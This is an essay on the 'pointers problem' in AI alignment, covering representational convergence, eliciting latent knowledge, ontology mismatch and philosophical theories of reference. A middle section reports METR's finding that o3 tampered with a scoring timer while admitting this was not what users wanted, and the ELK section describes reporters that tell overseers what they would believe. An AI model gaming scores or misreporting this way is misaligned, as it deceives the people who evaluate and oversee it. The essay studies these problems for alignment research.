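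Defenders of the hypothesis reply that vision models and language models directly share little training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes this point and adds that models trained on differently selected images also share structure. It also says that how to separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world is still an open question. Some evidence suggests that the convergence includes people. According to *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), vision models that perform better are more similar to one another and to activity in the human visual cortex.

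The source of the convergence matters less for the pointers problem than for philosophy. The mother doesn't mind whether an AI learned its concept of flourishing from the structure of the world or from reading novels, as long as it is her concept. But if the match depends on human data, it may not last in an AI that learns mainly from its own experiments. Researchers have also mostly compared models of images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that they have hardly studied models that predict the effects of actions, which a helper needs for planning.

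### Friendship, honesty and the limits of a score

None of these studies measured a concept such as friendship. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, is about a similar gap in the theory. Its author was studying natural latents and found that Wentworth and Lorell very rarely discussed friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The post reports no experiment, but it proposes a list of examples for testing the mathematics, from balls, oranges and a container of gas to monogamy and consciousness.

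One reader suggested adding honesty. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but we wouldn't normally call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI might see no more reason to be honest with us than we see to be honest with ants. A second reader contrasted a wartime ambush, which is deceptive but perhaps not dishonest, with waving a white flag to lure the enemy into a trap.

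A third view is that the word "dishonest" includes a judgement that the behaviour is bad, so people hesitate to apply it to deceptions they approve of. If so, what counts as dishonest depends partly on the speaker's values. An AI could learn where people draw the line but might have no use for the distinction in its own planning.

A high similarity score would not show that an AI has such a concept. Suppose network A represents each scene with 100 independent features of equal strength, one of which is whether the person in the scene is happy. Network B has the other 99 features and nothing for happiness. Given enough scenes, the CKA between them is

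99 / (√100 × √99) ≈ 0.995

So B gets an almost perfect score without the variable a helper would need. Now suppose network C has the same happiness feature as A, but its other 99 features are unrelated to A's. The CKA between A and C is 1/100, or 0.01, even though C has the right variable. The score averages over everything the networks represent, and what a person cares about may be a tiny part of that.

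Agreement between networks doesn't establish what their variables refer to either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night, the problem is to explain why it means "horse" and not "horse or badly lit cow". Two networks might likewise share a variable that is high both for happy people and for people who are good at faking a smile. The networks would agree perfectly, although neither would have a variable for happiness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the further possibility that two systems share a distinction that people have no adequate words for.

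### Does a capable AI know what we mean?

In the comments under *The Pointers Problem*, Richard Ngo said he expected a general AI to understand English very well. It would know what he meant by a word, and even what a more intelligent version of him, with more coherent concepts, would want the word to refer to. People could then find the variable that matches a human concept by describing the concept in a sentence. He thought the remaining difficulty was the "motivation problem" of getting the AI to care about that variable.

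Wentworth replied that a matching variable can exist even if nobody can direct the AI at it. He imagined an AI trained to maximise how often he pushes a button. He tells it that he will push the button if it designs a fusion power generator for him. The AI may know exactly what he means, but because its training rewards button presses rather than good generators, it may still give him a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice until after he has pushed the button.

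Ngo thought this combined two very different problems. In one, an alien agrees with you about what "happiness" refers to but doesn't care whether people are happy. In the other, a child wants ghosts to be happy. Ngo also worried that the requirement would depend on each system's motivations. One alien might obey any command it understood, while a second needed rewards and a third needed brain surgery. A fourth might come to share human values only after millennia of selective breeding. If a pointer has to be enough to make each of them do what we mean, specifying one starts to look like a complete plan for alignment.

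Wentworth answered that part of the task is the same in every case. Commands to the obedient alien must mention everything we care about that it wouldn't guess, rewards must go to what we want rather than to something that usually accompanies it, and the surgeon must find the right neurons. He calls this shared part the pointers problem. Another commenter doubted that people's own reward systems are so precise, although people do end up with values. Wentworth replied that designers would still need to know which values they wanted the finished system to have.

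Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between problems. As Ngo suggests, a sentence would be a good enough pointer if an AI reliably did what people meant. But developers would have to train the AI to do that, using some signal that rewards doing what people mean over merely appearing to, and choosing that signal is Wentworth's problem again.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, doubted that shared words imply shared concepts. An AI's concept of a fusion power generator might cover only the most efficient ways of producing fusion, while his own includes safety guidelines. He compared this to physicists of different periods, who used words such as "gravity" to mean rather different things.

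Another reader distinguished two kinds of understanding. An AI might know which things in its own model our words refer to, or it might just be very good at predicting what people will say and do when they hear those words. It isn't obvious that getting better at prediction eventually produces knowledge of what the words refer to.

Later work on language models gives Shimi's doubt some support. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model that passes an exam designed for people has shown understanding only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. In one of their examples, a model correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completes a poem of that kind with a word that doesn't rhyme. A person who gave that explanation could almost certainly apply it.

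A commenter writing after the release of GPT-4 granted that language models have flaws, but thought they had in effect solved the problem of telling an AI what we really mean. The commenter's example was a robot controlled by a language model. When asked to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table, even though no one has defined butter mathematically.

This is good evidence about everyday requests, and it makes some older worries about overly literal machines seem outdated. But a person can immediately see whether she has been handed the butter, whereas Wentworth's example depends on side effects that nobody notices in time.

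### Stating the goal and pursuing the score

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reported a case much like Wentworth's button. It had given OpenAI's model o3 a set of research engineering tasks that a program scores automatically. In one task, the model had to make some code run faster, but it tampered with the timer instead. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 attempts at these tasks, including all 21 attempts at one of them. On a broader set of tasks, the model cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the rates differed partly because the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

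METR also asked o3 ten times whether this sort of strategy was in line with what the user wanted, and o3 answered no each time.

So o3 could correctly describe what people wanted and still act to raise the score. This is evidence that putting a goal into words isn't enough to direct a system at it. It doesn't show that o3 had an internal variable for the user's intention and didn't act on it. Its answers about cheating may have come from predicting what people would say, using computations that played no part in the cheating itself. Its rate of cheating also varied enormously between tasks, and later models may behave differently.

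METR could recognise the cheating because its staff understood the tasks and could read what the model had done. In a harder case, people might have to rely on the AI to tell them whether it had done what they wanted.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

If an AI's model contains a variable for whether a friend is happy, a designer could try to train the AI to report that variable, and then reward it based on what it reports instead of on the friend's smiles. In a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this is difficult and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge.

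"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses as its main example an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond is still there at the end. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that displays a picture of it. The diamond still appears to be there in the predicted video. But to predict that video, the predictor probably had to work out what the thief would do, so its internal states contain the information that people need.

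The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident they know the answer. They want a direct translator, which finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor and puts it into words. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

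| Case | Where the diamond is | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts up a screen | Gone | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters give the right answers there. The reporters differ only in the third case, where people would be fooled. If some of these cases get into the training data by accident, training favours the simulator. For example, if people mislabel 50 of 10,000 questions, the simulator matches every label and the translator matches only 9,950.

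Better labels help, but they don't fully solve the problem. With more cameras, more time and AI assistants, the people labeling the data would spot the screen. But the reporter could learn to simulate these better-informed people, and its answers would still be wrong about any theft too subtle for them to detect.

The designers could also favour simpler reporters, since simulating a person sounds more complicated than reading off a fact. This should work if the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location. But a powerful predictor might represent the vault in terms very unlike ours, and translating those terms into "the diamond is in the vault" could take more computation than simulating a person. The predictor may also already contain a model of people, which a reporter that simulates a person could reuse.

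This is ontology mismatch inside a trained network. The translator has to map the human's latent variable to whatever corresponds to it in the predictor's model, while the simulator only has to compute the human's estimate of it. The evaluators described earlier, who see only part of what an AI does, create the same difficulty when they reward whatever looks best to them.

ARC invited solutions in early 2022 and paid $274,000 in prizes for promising ideas, but none of the 197 proposals it received solved the problem. Other researchers have since tested simpler versions on language models. Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's internal states for a feature that, like truth, has opposite values for a statement and its negation. Their method used no human labels, which they hoped would keep it from learning human mistakes. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues then showed that many other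 features meet the same condition. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the method could pick out her opinion instead of the truth.

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. They then trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the models' internal states. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the classifier. Different models may also represent truth similarly. *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Bürger and colleagues that language models of different sizes and families share a similar two-dimensional representation of truth.

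These results suggest that a language model's internal states often contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. But the researchers could check the answers themselves, and the models had learned from human text, so the models' concepts were probably fairly close to ours. ARC was asking about cases where neither is true, and the problem is still open for those cases.

In later work, ARC tries to avoid the translation. Normally the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is in the vault. If it forecasts the same picture for an unusual reason, such as a screen, a detector might pick up the difference and warn people without being able to describe what happened. Mallen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, and it flagged their models' untruthful behaviour fairly reliably.

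A warning shows that something is unusual, but not whether it is bad. A new and better lock might also change why the diamond stays in place, and to distinguish the lock from the screen, people would still need to know where the diamond is. A direct translator can answer a question only if the predictor's model contains information that answers it. If people asked whether the ghost in the vault is happy, the translator would have nothing to translate, although a human simulator could still give a confident answer.

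## What should a helper do when a valued variable matches nothing?

Several readers of Wentworth's post didn't see why the happiness of ghosts, his example of a latent with no referent, should trouble a helper. Someone can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, and if there are none, her wish isn't frustrated. Her utility might be the happiness of her friends plus the happiness of any ghosts. In a world without ghosts, the second term is zero whatever the helper does, so the helper can ignore it. One reader thought the worst outcome was that people and their AI systems would waste some time on things that don't exist.

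In his guide to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski grants that a wish like this causes no trouble, so he changes the example to make the person's other values depend on the ghosts.

### A morality built on ghosts

Suppose you and almost everyone you know try to keep the ghosts of your ancestors happy. You would cite the ghosts to explain why you tell the truth, work hard and don't murder your relatives, but then you learn that the ghosts don't exist.

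Demski points out that even this need not trouble a helper. You may already have beliefs about how to live in a world without ghosts, although you have never needed them, and a helper that knew you well could act on those. So he adds that you don't trust your own reaction. You would eventually find something to believe, but from where you stand now, you have no confidence that it would be good. He describes three ways you might react:

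- You drop the explanations but keep the values, so you go on thinking that lying is wrong.
- You drop every value that you used to explain by the ghosts. You still enjoy beauty, dancing and physical pleasure, but you no longer care much about truth, life or family.
- You keep some of these values and drop others, perhaps by asking which ones you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

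Even if the helper can predict that you would stop caring about truth and family, it shouldn't conclude that you want to, because you would like to think carefully before changing your values so much. You need philosophical help with the change, and Demski regards this as the essence of ontology mismatch.

A commenter on Demski's guide, who thinks of values as shards, doubted that real people are like this. In the commenter's view, only a few of a person's motivations take ghosts as an input. When she learns that there are no ghosts, those few stop affecting what she does, and the rest still lead her to protect her family. One can imagine a mind whose motivations nearly all depend on a variable that will later disappear, but the commenter didn't find that prospect very worrying.

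That is probably right about ghosts. People who lose their religion seldom lose their affection for their children, even if they used to explain it in religious terms. But the reply works only if few values depend on the missing variable, and some candidates are much more central than ghosts. Another reader mentioned the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who argues that conscious experience, as people ordinarily think of it, doesn't exist either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes a similar view called illusionism, which holds that when people look inward, they seem to find experiences with a special felt quality, but nothing in the brain has that quality. If illusionists are right, someone who wants her friend to feel happy has a latent that partly misdescribes what goes on in her friend, and the same is true of almost everyone's concern for anyone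 else. Illusionists do accept that people have inner states and misperceive them, so a helper would at least have real states to act on.

It can also be hard to tell whether a value was about ghosts at all. Someone may say she lights incense for the ghosts, but may also do it because her neighbours do or because she likes the smell. A commenter on Demski's guide noted that if there are no ghosts, her behaviour must have some other explanation, and parts of that explanation may be things she values. A helper that stopped buying incense once it had ruled out ghosts could therefore be making a mistake.

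### Many symptoms and no single condition

Demski's other example is depression, on the view that its symptoms cause one another with no hidden condition behind them. He supposes that people can't keep this more detailed picture in their heads but an AI system can. That is easy to believe, because a model that links every pair among 20 symptoms has 190 links, while a model with one hidden condition needs only 20.

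Depressed people, unlike the ghosts, are real, and they want help. The AI's model could suggest better treatments. In the human model, insomnia is only an effect of a hidden condition, so curing it leaves the condition untouched. In the AI's model, bad sleep lowers mood and low mood disturbs sleep, so curing the insomnia might undo the whole pattern. An AI that adopted the human model would never try this. An AI that kept its own model would need another way to tell whether it was doing what people wanted.

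### Translate, or report an error

Wentworth's general method for matching two models would return an error for any latent variable without a counterpart in the other model. If natural abstractions work as he expects, errors should be fairly rare. He thinks such a method, together with some other improvements, would probably get an AI close enough to human values for the remaining mistakes to be correctable.

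Returning an error is clearly better than forcing a match for the ghosts, but the AI still has to do something next. Deleting the variable from the utility function is the simplest option, and it can do a lot of harm. Suppose a person's utility function contains the happiness of her ancestors' ghosts and her own enjoyment of music. It doesn't contain honesty, because she values honesty as a way of keeping the ghosts happy. If the AI deletes the ghosts, it has no reason left to protect honesty. It has in effect chosen the most drastic of Demski's three reactions for her.

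It is less clear what the method should return for depression. If the symptoms reinforce one another strongly, a few of them are enough to show whether someone has the pattern, so the pattern is redundant across the symptoms, roughly as a natural latent has to be. But two symptoms that affect each other directly stay correlated even once you know that the person has the pattern, so mediation holds only loosely. Someone would have to decide how loose a match can be before the method reports an error.

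Demski thinks translation is almost the right idea. One reason he thinks it falls short is that there may be no good translation, and he would like the AI to recognise this because of how its goal is defined, not because of a rule added for such cases. The other is that the person being helped wants depression to end and doesn't particularly care whether the AI's vocabulary maps neatly onto hers.

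### Tracking what the person cares about

Demski suggests a different test. According to the person's model, the AI's estimates have to track the truth about the things she cares about, but the AI doesn't have to use that model itself. To show how she could trust the AI more than herself, he describes a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory.

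Some numbers show how this works. Suppose a woman believes that 20% of the people she meets are depressed, and that she judges correctly 80% of the time whether someone is. When she thinks that somebody is depressed, the probability according to her own model is only

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

Suppose she also believes that an AI judges correctly 95% of the time. When the AI says that someone is depressed, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.83 that the person is, so by her own model she should trust the AI's judgement over hers. The AI can reach its verdicts from a web of symptoms without having a variable for depression.

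Demski warns against training the AI to match the person's estimates instead. If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, they will agree in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of cases. A second AI that predicts what she will say agrees with her every time but is right in only 80% of cases. Training for agreement would therefore produce the less accurate AI, the human simulator that ARC worried about.

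The 95% is hard to justify because she can't observe depression directly. She has to rely on what she knows about the AI's design and record, and an AI that was good at appearing reliable could win her trust without deserving it. Demski asks for a robust correlation, which presumably has to hold despite the AI's own efforts. If the AI prescribed sedatives that masked the symptoms, an estimate of depression based on those symptoms would fall even though nobody felt better.

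He also accepts that the test is subjective. Because a hidden variable may not exist outside people's models, he thinks it is up to people to say what counts as a more accurate estimate of it. This is reasonable for depression, where most people would defer to good evidence about who recovers. It is less reassuring for ghosts, because a firm believer might think the village medium tracks the ghosts' moods best, and an AI that copied the medium would then pass the test.

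### Beliefs people would endorse

This is one reason Demski wants the AI to use the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection. He observes that people often discover that something they value doesn't exist. The AI should learn how people think they ought to handle such discoveries, so that it responds in ways they trust.

De Blanc made a similar suggestion in 2011, proposing that we find out how people reinterpret their values after their ontology changes. Demski asks instead which reinterpretations people would approve of. For example, some people who lose their faith become kinder and others become bitter. An AI that imitated the average of them would be following de Blanc's suggestion too literally. Under Demski's version, it would ask them which of these changes they were glad of.

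One reader thought this made the problem look fairly manageable. The AI, on this view, should work out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse, and use the adjusted concepts. Someone can want more tables even if tables aren't part of fundamental physics. Demski agreed, and said he was concerned about designs that don't do this. When he had argued in 2018 that an AI should start from human beliefs, many readers objected that it should use its own, better beliefs. One of them preferred an AI that maximises human utility according to its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when its plan differs too much from what people would approve.

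Demski would let the AI drop some human variables. If the standards of reasoning that people endorse would lead them to abandon the idea of depression, the AI could abandon it too and carry their values over to the symptoms. He also considers an AI that follows whatever policy people would expect to turn out well. Nobody has yet given a precise account of endorsement on reflection. The person who loses her belief in ghosts might endorse different values depending on whom she talks to first, and it is hard to say which conversation should count.

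### How could a helper with your beliefs do better than you?

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should receive the person's prior as well as her utility function. But an observer can infer someone's prior and utility function from her behaviour only by assuming that she acts nearly as well as her prior allows. An AI with the same prior and utility function would then seem to have no room to improve on her behaviour.

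Kosoy's answer is that the AI can see and do different things from the person it helps. Suppose a man gives a probability of 0.1 to the theory that the symptoms of depression cause one another and 0.9 to the theory that a hidden condition causes them, and that each patient's records are on average 1.01 times as likely under the first theory. After 20 patients, his probability for the first theory has risen only to 0.12. An AI that starts with the same beliefs but reads the records of 1,000 patients ends up with a probability above 0.999. It would then treat the insomnia, as he would have if he had seen the same records.

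This seems to leave something out, because people expect an AI to be cleverer than they are, not just better informed. Kosoy addresses this by including a programmable computer among the things the AI can use. For example, a chemist may accept all the physics that determines whether a drug binds to a protein but be unable to do the calculation. The AI can run the calculation as an action and treat the result as an observation. In effect, Kosoy says, the computer lets the AI consider a richer set of hypotheses than the person can.

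This explains how the AI could outperform the person, but not what her values amount to in a world she has never imagined. In Kosoy's scheme, every hypothesis comes with a map to the core model on which the rewards are defined. The theory that symptoms cause one another can therefore guide the AI only if its map specifies which combinations of symptoms count as depression. Likewise, the hypothesis that there are no ghosts needs a map that determines how good each ghostless world is. Demski's believer may have a prior that contains such a map, but she doesn't trust her own reaction, so an AI that followed the map would do exactly what she feared. Kosoy doesn't discuss either case. Kosoy's construction would serve the believer much better if it used the prior the believer would endorse instead of the one she has.

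### Rescuing the value

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article from the AI alignment website Arbital, recommends that when one thing turns out to consist of another, you should by default feel about the parts the way you felt about the whole.

Arbital's main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair, because they conclude that there is no heat, only particles that have no temperature of their own. Others conclude that the motion is heat and go on valuing it. The two groups agree about the physics, so Arbital argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" is a claim about what to value. It also argues that despair is an odd choice, because nobody had reason to expect the basic laws of nature to match the picture of the world that people are born with.

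Consistency alone can't settle the dispute, because an agent that has stopped caring about warmth and an agent that values the motion of particles can both be consistent, and neither wants to change. Arbital suggests that people who are still undecided ask themselves what they would have valued if they had always known the facts.

Arbital doesn't mention depression, but its advice applies easily. Depression turns out to be a pattern of symptoms that sustain one another, so someone who wanted to end depression should want to end the pattern. Someone who had learned this at school would be unlikely to conclude that nobody needed treatment. The case is harder if insomnia drives the pattern in some patients and grief drives it in others. People may then decide to value relief from both, or may come to feel differently about grief. This resembles Arbital's example of people who have always valued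 the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing.

The ghosts need different treatment because they don't turn out to consist of anything. Arbital's closest parallel is someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then concludes that there is no God. She could despair, attach her morality to the nearest thing to God, or go back to the feelings she had before she adopted the theory and work out from there what to value in a world without God. Arbital presents the last option as the most appealing. It makes the same point with caloric, the fluid that scientists once believed was heat. Someone who had come to value caloric should go back to valuing warmth, rather than start valuing electricity because it is the most similar thing to caloric that exists.

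Arbital doesn't always recommend moving a value to the nearest real thing. For the ancestor worshipper, doing so might mean obeying her oldest living relatives, who may be tyrants. The alternative is to ask what she felt about her family and about lying before anyone told her about ghosts. The same advice suits the medieval physician, who presumably wanted children to be well before he learned to want their humours in balance.

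Going back can also destroy something valuable. Arbital observes that the movement against slavery drew partly on the belief that God had created all souls equal, and few people would want to give up their opposition to slavery if that belief turned out to be false. A woman who learned honesty only through stories about ghosts might lose it in the same way. Arbital leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral beliefs an AI should try to preserve. One suggestion is to let someone review each method's results and reject any that horrify her. But ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people admire a glorious death in battle, and rejected a future that most of us prefer.

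A commenter on the article asked whether you should bring lemonade if a guest asks for orange juice and there is none. The answer depends on why she wanted the juice. Lemonade is fine if she is thirsty but useless if she is baking an orange cake. A helper replacing a missing variable needs to know why the person valued it, and a measure of similarity won't provide that information.

### What philosophers say about words that fit nothing exactly

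Philosophers have long debated how a word comes to refer to something, and what happens when people's beliefs about the thing are partly false. They weren't writing about AI helpers, and neither Wentworth nor Demski relies on their theories, so the applications to ghosts and depression here go beyond both literatures.

According to descriptive theories, a name refers to whatever fits the description that a speaker associates with it. The philosopher David Lewis extended this idea to the terms of scientific theories. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who tells a story about three unknown people, X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they are the people he was talking about. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis argues more generally that one can define a theory's new terms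 using only words people already understood. He also argues that the statements linking an old theory to a new one needn't be extra assumptions, because they can follow from these definitions.

This is attractive for the pointers problem because a latent in someone's world model is a lot like the detective's X. The model specifies what causes the latent and what the latent causes. An AI could look for whatever plays that role in its own model, and the role would determine the translation, so nobody would have to choose one. But in both of Demski's cases, nothing plays the role exactly.

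| | Depression | An ancestor's ghost |
|---|---|---|
| What people believe about it | Loss can set it off, it lasts for months, it goes with low mood and poor sleep, and it is one hidden condition | It was once a living relative, it survived death, it watches the family, and it can be happy or sad |
| Best candidate | A set of symptoms that keep one another going | The family's memories of the relative |
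| What the candidate lacks | Being one hidden condition | Nearly everything except lasting beyond death |

Lewis (1997) says in *Naming the Colours* that something that plays a role imperfectly may still deserve the name "quite well enough". He thinks a theory of colour has gone too far if it implies that colours don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view that a term has no referent if nothing comes close to playing its role. It contrasts light, which scientists kept when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, with demons, which they dropped because nothing in modern accounts of strange behaviour is remotely like an evil spirit. By this standard, "depression" would still refer to something, as "light" does, but "ghost" would not.

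Lewis's standard matches most people's intuitions about the two cases, but it doesn't specify how closely something must fit the role, or which parts of the role matter most. If there is no hidden condition behind depression, someone who wants depression to end because of the suffering loses nothing, while a company that has spent years developing a drug to act on that condition loses a great deal. A helper would have to weigh the parts of the role by what the person cares about.

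A term can also fail even though it refers to real things. The encyclopedia gives the example of weeds, which are real plants, but "weed" is a useless category for a botanist because it depends so much on people's attitudes. Some philosophers have argued that mental illness is similar. If depression is like this, an AI with an excellent scientific model may have no variable for it, just as a botanical model has none for weeds. A gardener could still reasonably ask the AI to get rid of the weeds, and the AI would have to learn which plants she didn't want.

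### Causes and natural properties

Saul Kripke objected that people can refer to things they are badly mistaken about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives his example of people who think that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's description, these people would be talking about Oppenheimer when they said "Einstein". Kripke proposed that someone first names a thing and that later speakers inherit the name from earlier ones, whatever they believe about the thing. He and Hilary Putnam took a similar view of words for natural kinds, such as "water", which referred to the same stuff before anyone knew any chemistry.

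On this view, "depression" refers to whatever was wrong with the patients for whom doctors introduced the word. If we discovered that there is no hidden condition, we would have learned something about depression, and the helper should keep trying to cure it. Lewis's standard leads to the same answer, but the causal theory would tolerate much larger mistakes. According to Pinder, descriptive theories require something that at least comes close to satisfying the description, while causal theories require only the right chain of users leading back to a first naming.

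The causal theory gives a less obvious answer about ghosts. The word may have begun with a draught in a dark house, but people who care about ghosts don't care about draughts, and Michael Devitt's version of the theory explains why the word needn't refer to them. He argues that someone who names a thing must have at least a roughly correct idea of what kind of thing it is, and a person who takes a draught for a spirit doesn't. Reference can also fail when people introduce a name by description. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and the name refers because that planet existed. "Vulcan" was the name for a planet supposed to be disturbing Mercury, but it refers to nothing because no such planet existed.

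Gareth Evans suggested that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. In his example, mathematicians find proofs in an urn with the name "Ibn Khan" on it and start crediting Khan with the proofs, although Khan was only the scribe who copied them. Evans thought their "Ibn Khan" referred to the mathematician who wrote the proofs. Most of what a family believes about its grandfather's ghost, such as his temper and his hatred of liars, comes from the grandfather. So "grandfather's ghost" might refer to the grandfather, who did exist and wanted his family to be honest. A helper could then respect the wishes he had when he was alive.

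Evans's other examples show that reference can drift. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but came to refer to the island after Marco Polo misunderstood the name. A helper's target could drift in a similar way. If doctors relied on an AI's diagnoses for long enough, "depression" might come to mean whatever the AI detects, which would make its diagnoses right by definition.

The two kinds of theory are closer than they look. Stalnaker reports in *Lewis on Intentionality* Lewis's view that descriptive theories can handle Kripke's examples if they allow a wider range of descriptions. One such description is "the man other people call Einstein", which fits Einstein even if the person using it is wrong about the bomb.

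Putnam raised a different problem for any theory that requires only a good fit. Far too many ways of assigning referents make people's beliefs come out true. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, the first part of Lewis's account of how to choose an interpretation is that it must fit a community's judgements, so that the sentences people find obvious are true and those they reject out of hand are false. Lewis answered Putnam that the referents should also be natural, meaning that they should correspond to real similarities between things and not to arbitrary collections.

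This matters for depression because an AI can create situations that nobody has seen before. Suppose it invents a drug that stops patients from complaining but doesn't make them feel any better. Two variables fit every past diagnosis equally well:

- the patient is caught in the pattern of symptoms
- the patient is caught in the pattern and hasn't taken the drug

If the AI used the second variable, it could end depression by giving everyone the drug. Lewis's preference for natural properties favours the first, because taking the drug makes no difference to the pattern. Wentworth's natural latents are another attempt to use the structure of the world to choose between such candidates. But naturalness can only help choose among candidates that already fit reasonably well, so it doesn't provide a referent for the ghosts.

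Even a correct theory of reference might not settle what the helper should do. Suppose Evans's account is right and the worshipper's word for her grandfather's ghost refers to her grandfather. She may still say that she cared about pleasing him only because she thought he was watching, and that his wishes stopped mattering when he died. Or she may be relieved to find that she can go on honouring him. A helper that knew only what her word referred to couldn't tell which reaction she would have after thinking it over.
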